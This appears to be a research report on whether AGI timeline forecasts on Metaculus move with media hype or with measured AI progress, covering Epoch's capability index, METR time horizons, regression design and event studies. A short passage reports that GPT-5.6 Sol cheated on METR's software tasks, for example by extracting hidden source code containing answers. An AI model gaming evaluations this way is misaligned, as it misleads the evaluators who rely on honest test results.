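The choice of search term also affects what search data measure. "AGI" also stands for adjusted gross income, which Americans look up when they file their taxes in spring. Many people search for "ChatGPT" just to open it, which doesn't show that they have been reading about AI's future.

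GDELT, a database that monitors online news around the world, measures press coverage more directly. The share of articles that mention AI is a better measure than their number, which also rises when the database adds news sites. However, if 200 local papers reprint one agency report, it counts 200 times. A simple count also doesn't distinguish an article about imminent AGI from one about an AI bubble, although they might move forecasts in opposite directions.

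Wikipedia's figures are actual counts of page visits, so a new peak does not change earlier counts. Each article also has its own count, and someone who opens the one on artificial general intelligence is probably interested in the topic. Investment news is the hardest to date because a funding round may leak one month, be officially announced the next and close later still, and a headline figure may cover several years of spending.

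Opinion polls can also measure public attention, but they are too coarse to track it monthly. According to Epoch AI, the share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem rose from about 0.4% in 2024 to 0.625% in 2025. The 2025 share would be about six people in a poll of 1,000.

None of these measures tracks the attention of forecasters, so all of them may understate its effect. Metaculus has a feature that comes closer, NewsMatch, which displays articles beside a question and lets users vote on whether they were helpful. With a dated record of those articles, an analyst would know what forecasters on that question could have seen. The number of predictions per day would be a poor substitute because new predictions move the median, so the number would be correlated with revisions whether or not attention had any influence.

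### Epoch's capability index

Individual AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Once a benchmark is saturated, the best systems score so highly that their scores no longer show which is better. So a measure of AI progress from 2020 to 2026 has to link several generations of tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with 41 benchmarks. It assigns a capability to each AI model and a difficulty and a slope to each benchmark, then chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. The formula is

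expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one and 5% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark is about three units more difficult. A new model scores 88% on the hard benchmark, which puts its capability two units above that benchmark's difficulty and about five units above the old model's capability. The easy benchmark alone would hardly show the size of this improvement, because the new model would score about 99% on it and a model two units weaker would score 95%.

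The index's units are arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI scaled the index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a five-point difference corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's task horizon, described below.

Epoch requires results on at least four benchmarks before it includes a model. Some results come from developers, who may select flattering ones, so Epoch adds results from its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the bias. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Combining many benchmarks averages out the quirks of each, but it can't account for skills that none of them measure. Because Epoch fits all the results together, a new result for one model can slightly change the scores of others.

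### METR's task horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress in human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Task length is how long a human expert takes, not how long the AI works. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and computers can score them automatically.

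METR gives a model each task several times and fits a curve to the results. As a March analysis by METR (2026) explains, the curve is

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.6, so the curve gives it an 81% chance on a one-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task.

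The 12-hour figure is very rough. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of AI progress at a recent estimate of one doubling every four months. Successive models attempt the same tasks, so they probably share some of the error, and comparisons between them may be more reliable than this interval suggests. Still, a typical month of progress is only a quarter of a doubling, which is small relative to the interval.

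Some of the uncertainty comes from the shape of the curve. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made METR's method fit a shallow curve that falls to 50% only at long task lengths. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Excluding publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

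The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

By May 2026, AI systems were exceeding the range that METR's tasks could measure reliably. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 depending on how METR counted these attempts, and that METR considered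 none of the figures reliable. The series is therefore effectively unusable in a monthly regression from that point on.

METR resumed its time horizon plot in November with a new set of tasks, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models lag on work that requires judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. A forecaster who thinks AGI depends on judgement could therefore read the update as bad news, while a measure based on coding tasks records a gain.

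### What forecasters knew at the time

METR and Epoch revise past scores, so an analyst who downloads today's table gets numbers that forecasters had not seen when they made their predictions. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). By April 2026, Lee was giving METR's figure as 3 hours. A forecaster who had expected two and a half hours would have been disappointed in August and might have moved her AGI date later. An analyst using the 3-hour figure would record a positive surprise and wrongly conclude that she had moved her date later in response to good news.

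The main reason for the change was METR's new task suite of January 2026, which had 228 tasks instead of 170 and more than twice as many long ones. The measured trend changed along with the individual scores. METR had estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, put current growth at about tenfold a year, took this as a sign of short timelines, and gave a median forecast of three years to AGI.

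The re-estimate involved no new AI system, but it was still evidence that recent progress had been faster than people thought. It belongs in the data for January 2026, when forecasters could first react to it. Likewise, a correction that METR made on 3 March counts as a negative surprise in that month. METR's method had penalised steep curves, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models, and the correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress at the four-month rate.

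Model release dates are also an unreliable guide to when forecasters could see METR's measurements. METR published GPT-5's time horizon at about the time of the model's release but took around two months with GPT-5.2, and it does not measure every model. For each month, the analyst should use METR's log of updates and archived copies of its pages to reconstruct the latest figures available to forecasters.

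Publication dates help establish what people knew, but they also tie measured progress to attention. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter, attributes a weekend of excitement on X to METR's result for Mythos. Lee thinks METR's chart has done a lot to create the impression that AI progress is accelerating. When a measurement makes news, measured progress and attention jump in the same week, which makes their effects on forecasts hard to separate.

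### Turning scores into surprises

Calculating a capability surprise requires a record of the scores people forecast. Few such records exist, but the website AI Digest collected a good set for 2025 by asking 421 people to predict year-end scores on several benchmarks. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3, which came out during the survey.

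| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

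All five scores rose substantially, so an analyst who used raw progress would count all five as good news. The surprises, meaning the differences between actual and forecast gains, were close to zero for two scores, negative for one and clearly positive for two. On average, the gains were about 15% larger than the forecasters had expected.

The size of some surprises depends on who did the testing. The 24% starting score on FrontierMath came from OpenAI, while Epoch measured about 19% for o3 in its own tests. Since the final result also came from Epoch, the true gain over the year was probably larger than the table shows.

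An analyst can combine surprises in different units by dividing each by the uncertainty forecasters reported. Many respondents gave ranges they considered 80% likely to contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, which is close enough to 80% to use the ranges as a rough scale.

The same survey shows why benchmarks alone may not be enough. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. If this persuaded people that AI was more useful than they had thought, they had reason to bring their AGI dates forward. A regression with only benchmark surprises would omit that evidence and could attribute its effect to press coverage of the companies' growth. But part of the revenue surprise came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, based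 on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion.

Epoch also found a hint of overreaction to o3. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result before o3's release and about 10% above it afterwards. Different people may have answered before and after, so this could be a composition effect. Even if the same people did change their minds, their later forecasts were closer to the result.

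These respondents are a different group from the Metaculus forecasters. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and X, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Respondents with earlier AGI dates also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so a result could fall below their forecasts but exceed everyone else's. Ideally, the same people would forecast both benchmarks and AGI, and the analyst would calculate a separate surprise for each person.

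The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts, provides a comparable forecast for 2026. In April and May, its median expert expected the best 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by the remaining 18 minutes in just over two weeks. Only answers given before 8 May can show what experts expected without knowing this result.

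Comparing a year-end forecast with a measurement from May requires an assumption about growth in between. If the experts started from Opus 4.6's horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes in mid-April and expected steady exponential growth to 3.4 hours by year-end, they would have expected about 1 hour 17 minutes on 8 May. The measured horizon was 2.4 times as long, a surprise of nearly 1.3 doublings. This estimate is rough because another model may already have had a longer horizon than Opus 4.6 at 80% reliability, and both horizons are uncertain.

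If the analyst assumes smooth progress, the expected score keeps rising between releases while the best score doesn't change. Most months then show a small disappointment and a few show a large positive surprise, even if progress over the year is exactly as expected. A forecaster who knows that progress comes in jumps won't react to the quiet months. Continually updated forecasts of the year-end score would avoid the problem, because their change just after a release measures the surprise directly. On Metaculus, though, the analyst would have to wait for enough people to update their forecasts.

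METR's November update complicates the comparison at the end of 2026, because the same model could have a different horizon on the new tasks than on the old ones. To separate progress from the effect of changing the tasks, an analyst needs scores for at least a few models on both sets.

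## Regressions over time

No published study appears to regress revisions of AGI forecasts on both attention and capability surprises, although several works supply parts of such an analysis. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a year of benchmark forecasts with results, but doesn't measure how the surprises affected forecast AGI dates. Sarma and colleagues rate signals of when AGI will come, such as computing power and capital investment, but don't estimate how far forecasts move when a signal changes. Belsunces Gonçalves connects timelines to funding cycles without a statistical test. The closest to the full regression is a comment under a March 2023 forum post, which relates the Metaculus forecast only to the calendar date.

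### A straight line to October 2025

Chris_Leong (2023) wrote in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* on 24 March that he found the new Metaculus dates concerning. A commenter, Gabe M, plotted the forecasts on the harder question against the dates when they were made and fitted a straight line. On that line, the forecast date moved 5.5 years earlier for each year that passed.

He then extended the line to the day when the predicted date would equal the date of the prediction. The predicted date was moving 5.5 years earlier with each year that passed, so the time remaining was shrinking by 6.5 years per year. On the extended line, it reached zero on 9 October 2025. An earlier download of the data had given him a slope of 6.5 instead of 5.5 and a crossing in June 2025.

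Another commenter, gwern, pointed out that the forecasts formed an upside-down V, drifting later throughout 2021 and then dropping steeply in 2022 and 2023. A single straight line fits that shape badly. In March 2023 the line was at about 2040, while the actual forecast was about 2033. Gabe M therefore fitted a second line to the predictions made from 2022 onwards. It fell by 16 years per year and reached the present on 31 October 2023. The second line passed through 2033 in March 2023, so it matched the latest forecasts much better, but its extrapolation failed two years sooner than the first line's.

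AGI did not arrive on either date, and the forecasts stopped following the regression lines. The Metaculus readings on either side of 9 October 2025 were July 2032 and June 2033, about where the forecast had been in March 2023. At 5.5 years per year, the forecast should have moved 14 years earlier over that period. In any case, forecasters who believed in the line would have moved straight to its end instead of following it down.

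The commenters also disagreed about what had happened around December 2021, when the drop seemed to begin. gwern couldn't think of an event that would explain it. If the drop had begun in February 2022 or later, he could have pointed to a run of impressive models such as PaLM and DALL-E 2. A third commenter, dsj, replied that the data were too noisy to date the drop to a month, since some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than some made in late 2021. dsj suggested chain-of-thought prompting as a possible cause. In this technique, which people were starting to notice around then, a language model writes out its intermediate steps.

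dsj also proposed a different shape, in which the forecasts took one steep step in early 2022 and then stayed roughly flat. If so, the 16 years per year was never a continuing trend, only a single jump averaged over the months after it. The forecasts since 2023 fit this reading better than either line. A single step also calls for a different kind of explanation, because steady growth in AI capabilities or coverage would not produce one. Part of it may be a composition effect, given the influx of forecasters in April 2022.

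### Why the calendar can't separate hype from progress

Even a line that fitted perfectly would not show why the forecasts moved. Suppose, for illustration, that Epoch's index rises by 15 points a year and the number of articles about AI doubles every year. On Gabe M's first line, the forecast then moves 5.5 years earlier per year, which is equivalent to 4.4 months earlier per index point or 5.5 years earlier per doubling of coverage. An analyst would get the same fit by regressing the forecast on time, the index or the number of doublings, and could therefore attribute the change to time, progress or media coverage.

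Two series can also appear related when nothing connects them. Suppose two people in different cities each toss a coin every month, and step forward for heads and back for tails. After five years, both will usually be some distance from where they began. A regression of one person's position on the other's will often show a strong relationship, because each position is the sum of all the earlier steps and so changes slowly. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974), Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated series that wander in this way, and the standard test showed a significant relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs.

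The usual remedy is to analyse changes instead of levels. One person's toss this month is unrelated to the other's, so regressing one person's steps on the other's finds a false relationship only about as often as the test allows, normally 5% of the time. The formula for AGI forecasts already uses changes, if the analyst measures attention relative to its usual level. The constant a then captures any steady trend.

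However, changes are noisier than levels. A few careless entries on Metaculus hardly affect a five-year trend, but they can account for most of a month's revision. Epoch's index typically rises by only about 1.2 points a month, so a small error in one model's score can make a good month look bad. Differencing therefore removes one false result but makes it more likely that attention will look more important than it is, because noise in the index has that effect, as explained earlier.

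### When the evidence arrived

An analyst also has to assume how long forecasters take to respond to new evidence. One commenter under Chris_Leong's post argued that most people got this evidence only when companies released their systems to the public. Until then, the commenter said, news about AGI sounded as breathless as cryptocurrency scams, and nobody without access could tell GPT-4, which worked, from IBM's Watson, which the commenter thought did not. Researchers with early access had known for longer. The same unexpected advance can therefore reach different forecasters many months apart.

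People may also fail to act on evidence they already have. In November 2026, many forecasters moved their dates earlier after a METR report about progress inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thought most of these revisions were in the right direction but months late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. He also worried that some people were now overreacting.

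If he is right about the delay, a regression that compares each revision only with the same month's news would give the wrong answer. It would link the large November revision to that month's heavy coverage and miss the connection with evidence from earlier in the year. The revision would look like a response to hype, even though the report had only prompted people to accept what they should already have believed.

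Adding surprises from earlier months to the formula can fix this, provided that the analyst's measure includes the relevant evidence. A benchmark index, for example, would not include a company's statements about its own research. Adding more months also leaves less data to estimate each coefficient. With the current month and six earlier ones for both surprise and attention, the formula has 15 coefficients, including the constant, so 60 months of data provide only four months per coefficient.

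The more lags and measures an analyst tries, the more likely at least one regression is to give a false positive. For example, four measures of attention, three lags and two Metaculus questions make 24 possible regressions. If attention had no effect and the 24 tests were independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The tests overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still far above 5%. An analyst could therefore report only the regressions that support their existing view of whether hype affects forecasts.

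### What 60 months can detect

Even when an analyst uses changes, attention and progress tend to rise in the same months. Suppose that surprise and attention have a correlation of 0.8. Surprise then accounts for 64% of the variance in attention, and only the remaining 36% helps separate their effects. The variance of each estimated coefficient is 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8, times as large as it would be if the two were uncorrelated. Sixty months of such data are therefore about as informative about each coefficient as 22 months in which the two are uncorrelated.

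This problem, called collinearity, makes the estimates imprecise without biasing them. Leaving attention out of the formula would make the estimate for surprise look much more precise, but that estimate would include whatever effect attention has. Data from more months in which attention and surprise moved differently would help.

A related limit is statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With 60 monthly observations, a regression has that much power only if the partial correlation between attention and revisions is above about 0.35. This is the correlation that remains after removing from both variables whatever surprise can predict. At 0.35, attention would explain 12% of the variance in revisions that surprise leaves unexplained. To detect a partial correlation of 0.2 with the same power, an analyst would need about 195 months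 of data, or more than 16 years.

Suppose, for illustration, that monthly forecast revisions typically vary by 8% of the time remaining until AGI, after allowing for surprises. If attention and surprise were unrelated, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect from a typical burst of attention would be 2.8%, or about two months when AGI is six years away. If their correlation were 0.8, that minimum would rise to 4.7%, or more than three months. The study could easily miss a smaller effect of hype, even one that recurred every few months and added up to years.

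Adding the second Metaculus question would not double the information, because forecasters on both questions see the same news and many of them are probably the same people.

### The months after GPT-5

Dated copies of Anthony's Metaculus question page on weakly general AI show the forecast before and after OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025. The median moved 13 days earlier, from 2 May 2027 on 18 July to 19 April 2027 on 31 August. Only 11 people joined in between. Under Metaculus's weighting, they would have held at most about an eighth of the weight, so their forecasts probably did not mask a large change among the existing forecasters.

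The large movement came afterwards. In the 60 days between the August reading and 30 October, the forecast on Anthony's page moved 181 days later, to 17 October 2027. A forecast that slips by one day for each day AGI doesn't arrive would explain about a third of that change. The rest could be a slow response to GPT-5 or a response to something else that autumn.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) shows how a forecast can move later even when progress is faster than average. Its author had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have led to AI systems with a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then. METR's first figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. Progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate, despite several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. The author concluded that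 AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely.

Epoch's index can be used to estimate roughly how surprised the whole community was. The best score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 150.5 around the end of October, and to 162.5 by 26 July 2026. If forecasters expected 14.5 points a year, which is in the middle of Epoch's estimates of the recent trend, they would have expected a gain of 3.3 points between 9 August and 30 October. The actual gain was 0.5, a surprise of −2.8. Over the next 269 days they would have expected a gain of 10.7 points, and the actual gain was 12, a surprise of +1.3.

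On 26 July 2026, the Metaculus medians were October 2032 for the first general AI system and 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI. The table compares the forecast movements with the surprises. The adjusted figures subtract one month of drift for each month that passed. Negative figures mean an earlier date.

| Question and period | Months passed | Median moved (months) | Adjusted for drift (months) | Index surprise (points) |
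|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI, 9 August to 30 October 2025 | 2.7 | +11 | +8 | −2.8 |
| General AI, 30 October 2025 to 26 July 2026 | 8.8 | −8 | −17 | +1.3 |
| Weakly general AI, 31 August to 30 October 2025 | 2.0 | +6 | +4 | −1.9 |
| Weakly general AI, 30 October 2025 to 26 July 2026 | 8.8 | +10 | +1 | +1.3 |

The forecast for the harder question moved later after disappointing progress and earlier after good progress, as expected from the surprises. The forecast for the easier question moved later both times. The second time, it moved 311 days over a period of 269 days, so nearly all of the movement could be drift. By 20 June 2026, when the Metaculus forecast was 23 June 2028, it had moved 250 days in 233, which is even closer to the time elapsed. Forecasters on the easier question hardly seem to have reacted to nine months of better-than-expected progress.

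If the drift was only half a day per day, the two adjusted figures are about +10 and −12 months for the harder question and about +5 and +6 months for the easier one. The harder question's figures still fit the surprises, but the easier question's figures fit them worse.

The positive surprise in the second period is fragile, because it would become a disappointment if forecasters had expected more than 16.3 points a year. But they may have expected less than the trend. When Epoch AI examined why respondents had underestimated progress on Cybench by 20 points, it found that some had stressed the benchmark's difficulty instead of extrapolating from past results. Todd found that even his trend extrapolations, published in March 2025, were too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) also records a positive surprise on a second measure, the 50% time horizon. By early March,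 the author's mid-January forecast for the year already seemed clearly too conservative.

Nobody appears to have matched an attention series to these periods, although the GDELT database or Wikipedia page views could supply one. Hype could explain the harder question only if coverage was unusually light in the autumn of 2025 and unusually heavy in the following nine months. A simple count of articles might not settle even that, because it would treat all articles about AGI alike. On 30 October 2025, Metaculus displayed three recent articles on Anthony's page. In the first, Sam Altman said OpenAI would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Another said OpenAI had an AGI problem, and in the third the head of the software company Replit said the economy didn't need true AGI. Only the first gives an obvious reason to expect AGI soon.

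Even a perfect attention series could not explain why, from October 2025 to July 2026, one date moved eight months earlier and the other ten months later, since media coverage and AI progress were the same for both. The difference must come from the questions or the people answering them. Drift should matter more for the easier question if its forecasters put a lot of probability on the next few months. The easier question also requires someone to test a single system on Montezuma's Revenge and an old-fashioned Turing test. AI companies have little commercial reason to do this, so better models may not bring that date much nearer.

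For either question, two periods can illustrate the method but can't show whether hype affects forecasts. The formula has three unknowns, a, b and c, so countless combinations of them fit two observations perfectly, including some in which attention is the main influence and some in which it has no effect.

### A sharp move and a misleading median

Both Metaculus forecasts then moved abruptly. By 26 October 2026, three months after the July reading, the date for general AI had moved almost two years earlier, to 8 November 2030, and the date for weakly general AI about a year earlier, to 3 September 2027. Both explanations predict this kind of movement. According to Planned Obsolescence, there was a flurry of news in the summer of 2026 about AI systems proving dozens of obscure theorems. Its author had forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and first concluded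 that this forecast had clearly failed, but found the matter more ambiguous on a closer look. Because the proofs were evidence of progress and the news about them was media attention, it would be hard to separate their effects with a monthly regression.

The October figure for weakly general AI also has a technical problem, because a quarter of the community's probability was on dates that had already passed. The lower quartile was 23 September 2026, more than a month before the reading. Some users may not have updated old forecasts. Others may believe that an existing system already meets the criteria and that Metaculus will eventually recognise it.

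If old forecasts are the explanation, the published median is too early. Once the quarter of the probability that lies in the past is removed, the new median is the date with 62.5% of the original probability before it. That date is in early October 2028 if the probability is spread evenly between the published median and the upper quartile (1 November 2029). This correction moves the median 13 months later, which is more than it has moved since July. The July figure also needs a correction, which could be larger or smaller than this one, so the true size of the change is uncertain.

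Over a longer period, the harder question shows much less movement. Its median moved about seven months later in 20 months, from April 2030 in February 2025 to November 2030 in October 2026. After subtracting a drift of one day later per day elapsed, the median moved about 13 months earlier. Todd's finding that almost everyone had underestimated progress over roughly the same period would justify an earlier forecast. But a regression on the two endpoints would not show that the median moved to 2033 and back between them.

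### A specification fixed in advance

An analyst could reduce the temptation to search for a result by publishing the analysis choices before collecting the attention data. The following choices suit the available records.

| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Period | About 72 months of the harder Metaculus question |
| Outcome | Monthly percentage change in the time remaining to the median, adjusted for drift |
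| Progress | Surprise in Epoch's index, divided by its typical monthly variation |
| Attention | Share of news articles that mention AI, compared with its average over the previous year |
| Lags | The same month and the two before it, for both variables |
| Control | Newly announced spending on computing power, with results reported with and without it |
| Reversal | The revision over the following three months, regressed on attention |

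To adjust for drift without assuming a rate, the analyst removes past dates from last month's and this month's distributions, then takes the difference between their medians.

The regression should not control for the number of new forecasters. If heavy coverage attracts people who expect AGI sooner, controlling for their arrival would hide one way attention changes the published forecast. If Metaculus provided individual forecasts, the analyst could instead rerun the regression on returning forecasters only and compare the results.

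The progress data should contain only the results people could see in each month, because later corrections can greatly change how far a result seems to be from expectations. For example, after Epoch AI published its review of the 2025 forecasts, the author raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the gap between the result and the median forecast of 60%. For the years before Epoch's index existed, the analyst would have to reconstruct it from the benchmark results available at the time. Expected progress should come from recorded forecasts where they exist, and otherwise from the trend as it appeared then.

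The test also needs a threshold for an effect large enough to matter. A reasonable choice is a 5% change in the forecast time until AGI following a typical burst of attention, added up over the three months. For a forecast that puts AGI six years away, that is 3.6 months. The threshold is slightly above the 4.7% that was reliably detectable with 60 months of data in the example above, although estimating three lags instead of one would reduce the precision.

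The results would favor the hype explanation if the combined coefficient on attention was negative, the reversal coefficient was positive, and both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. This would mean that forecast dates moved earlier during heavy coverage and later again afterwards. The results would favor the evidence explanation if the combined coefficient on surprise was negative, its interval excluded zero, and the interval for attention lay entirely between −5% and +5%.

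If the coefficient on attention were clearly negative but there was no sign of a reversal, the result would not favor either side, since informative coverage and successive bursts of hype could both produce it. If both intervals were wide, the data would be too weak to tell which side is right.

The reversal test is the most likely to fail even if the hype explanation is true, because 72 months contain only 24 separate three-month periods. With so few, a study has 80% power only for correlations above about 0.55, and hype would have to dominate the later movements of the forecast to produce such a correlation. The analyst should respond to a failed test by extending it to new months, since lowering the standard after seeing the data would defeat the purpose of fixing it in advance.

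## Event studies around model releases

An event study compares the days around particular events, such as the release of a new AI model, with other days, whereas a monthly regression uses every month, including the many in which little happened. In the most thorough event study for AI, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested whether US government bond yields move when AI companies release new models. (A bond's yield is the yearly return an investor gets by holding it until it matures.) They also used Metaculus forecasts to judge whether each release was good news about AI progress. They revised the study heavily between September 2025 and July 2026, and their most direct test of AGI forecasts appears only in the earlier version.

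### How an event study works

In an event study, the analyst first chooses the dates. For the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose these companies because their models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard where users compare two answers without knowing which model wrote each.

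Andrews and Farboodi use a window that runs from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after it, or about six weeks. They also tried 30 days either side. The window starts before the release because some people learn about a model early. A longer window captures slower reactions but also includes more unrelated news.

The analyst then adds up the daily changes over the window. This is simple for one isolated release, but 16 of the 30 dates fell in 2025, and their windows overlap. For example, 6 August 2025 was the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and the day before OpenAI released GPT-5. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression that treats the change in yields on such a day as the sum of a typical day-after effect and a typical day-before effect. It uses all the releases together to estimate the typical effect for each day of the window. Releases surely differ in their effects,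 so the estimates mix different effects together. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge this but consider it better than ignoring the overlap.

The last step is to check whether chance could explain the result. A permutation test does this by repeating the calculation on thousands of sets of random dates. Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets, each with as many dates from every calendar year as the real list. Suppose yields fell further around the real dates than in all but 99 of the random sets. The p-value is then about 4%, meaning that a result this extreme in either direction would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no effect and were equally likely on any trading day of their year.

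The method suits AGI forecasts because it accounts for trends. If the Metaculus median falls steadily over a year, it falls around random dates as well as release dates, and non-arrival drift also affects both sets of dates alike. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate these trends from the effect of a release.

### Do AGI forecasts move?

An informal comparison from March 2023 shows the problem. After OpenAI released GPT-4, a participant in an online discussion used Metaculus's graphs to compare forecasts on six questions before and after the release. A reply counted four of the six as having moved to earlier dates. If each forecast had been equally likely to move either way, at least four would have moved earlier 34% of the time. That figure is too low, because AGI dates had been falling steeply since early 2022 and most forecasts would probably have moved earlier in any week.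 Many of the same people also forecast on several questions, so the six movements are not independent.

GPT-4 may not have surprised these forecasters much, which would have given them little reason to change their AGI dates. One participant found it close to what they had expected in the days before the release. Another thought it looked like the obvious successor people might have predicted in May 2020.

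In the September 2025 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi tested whether forecasts on both Metaculus questions moved around model releases. They measured how far each forecast moved from 15 days before a release to 15 days after it, took the median across releases in 2023 and 2024, and compared it with movements around random dates. The forecast date for weakly general AI moved significantly earlier. The date for the first general AI system showed no clear change, and if anything moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that forecasters may have seen the new models as steps towards weak AGI but thought that full AGI needed more fundamental progress. MIT Sloan's article on the study, *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, mentions only the result for weakly general AI.

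The result was significant for the easier question but not for the harder one, which is weak evidence against hype. Users of the same site saw the same headlines, so general excitement should have moved both dates. Better language models are directly relevant to the easier question's mathematics exam and Turing test, but much less relevant to assembling a model car, which the harder question requires. Forecasters who responded to evidence therefore had more reason to revise the easier question. However, a significant result on one question and an insignificant result on the other do not show that the two differ. The Metaculus median also responds slowly, so 15 days may have been too short for the harder question.

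### Bond yields and good news about AI

The July 2026 version drops this test and uses the harder Metaculus question to sort the releases instead. The table shows the main changes.

| | September 2025 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 15 releases in 2023 and 2024 | 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025 |
| Companies | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
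| Calculation | Median change across releases | Regression that allows for overlapping windows |
| Random dates | From the whole period | From the same calendar year as the real ones |
| Use of Metaculus | Tests whether forecasts on two questions moved | Sorts releases by the direction of one forecast |

In both versions, long-term bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. In the newer version, the p-values after correcting for testing many bonds are 0.039 for the shorter window and 0.132 for the longer one.

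Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by how the Metaculus median moved over the shorter window. It moved earlier around 17 releases, which they call "faster", and later around 13, which they call "slower". Yields fell significantly only around the "faster" releases (corrected p = 0.007, versus 0.976 for the "slower" ones).

The fall in yields is puzzling because investors who expect AI to make everyone much richer, or to kill everyone, have less reason to save, which should push yields up. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several possible explanations, including that AI may enrich wealthy households, who save more of their money. Bond yields are therefore a poor gauge of when investors expect AGI.

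The link between yields and forecasts still suggests that the Metaculus revisions were more than stray entries by a few users. Across the 30 releases, the rank correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in yields was 0.50 for 10-year bonds and 0.59 for 20-year bonds. (A rank correlation compares the order of two sets of values instead of their sizes.) With the longer window, the correlations fell to 0.15 and 0.17, too low to distinguish from zero.

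The test also overstates the evidence for the higher figures because it treats the 30 releases as separate observations. Five of them came between 30 January and 27 February 2025, so their windows contain many of the same movements in both series. Even a strong correlation would not be evidence against hype, since investors and forecasters could have reacted to the same excited coverage.

To rule out other economic news, Andrews and Farboodi added three daily measures to the regression: how economic data compared with expectations, how much volatility investors expected in the stock market, and how positive economic news was. They included 15 earlier days of each. The fall in longer-term bond yields around "faster" releases remained significant. It also remained significant when they drew the random dates from days with central bank meetings, technology conferences or official statistics.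 None of these checks measures attention to AI, so they cannot show whether investors reacted to the models or to the publicity.

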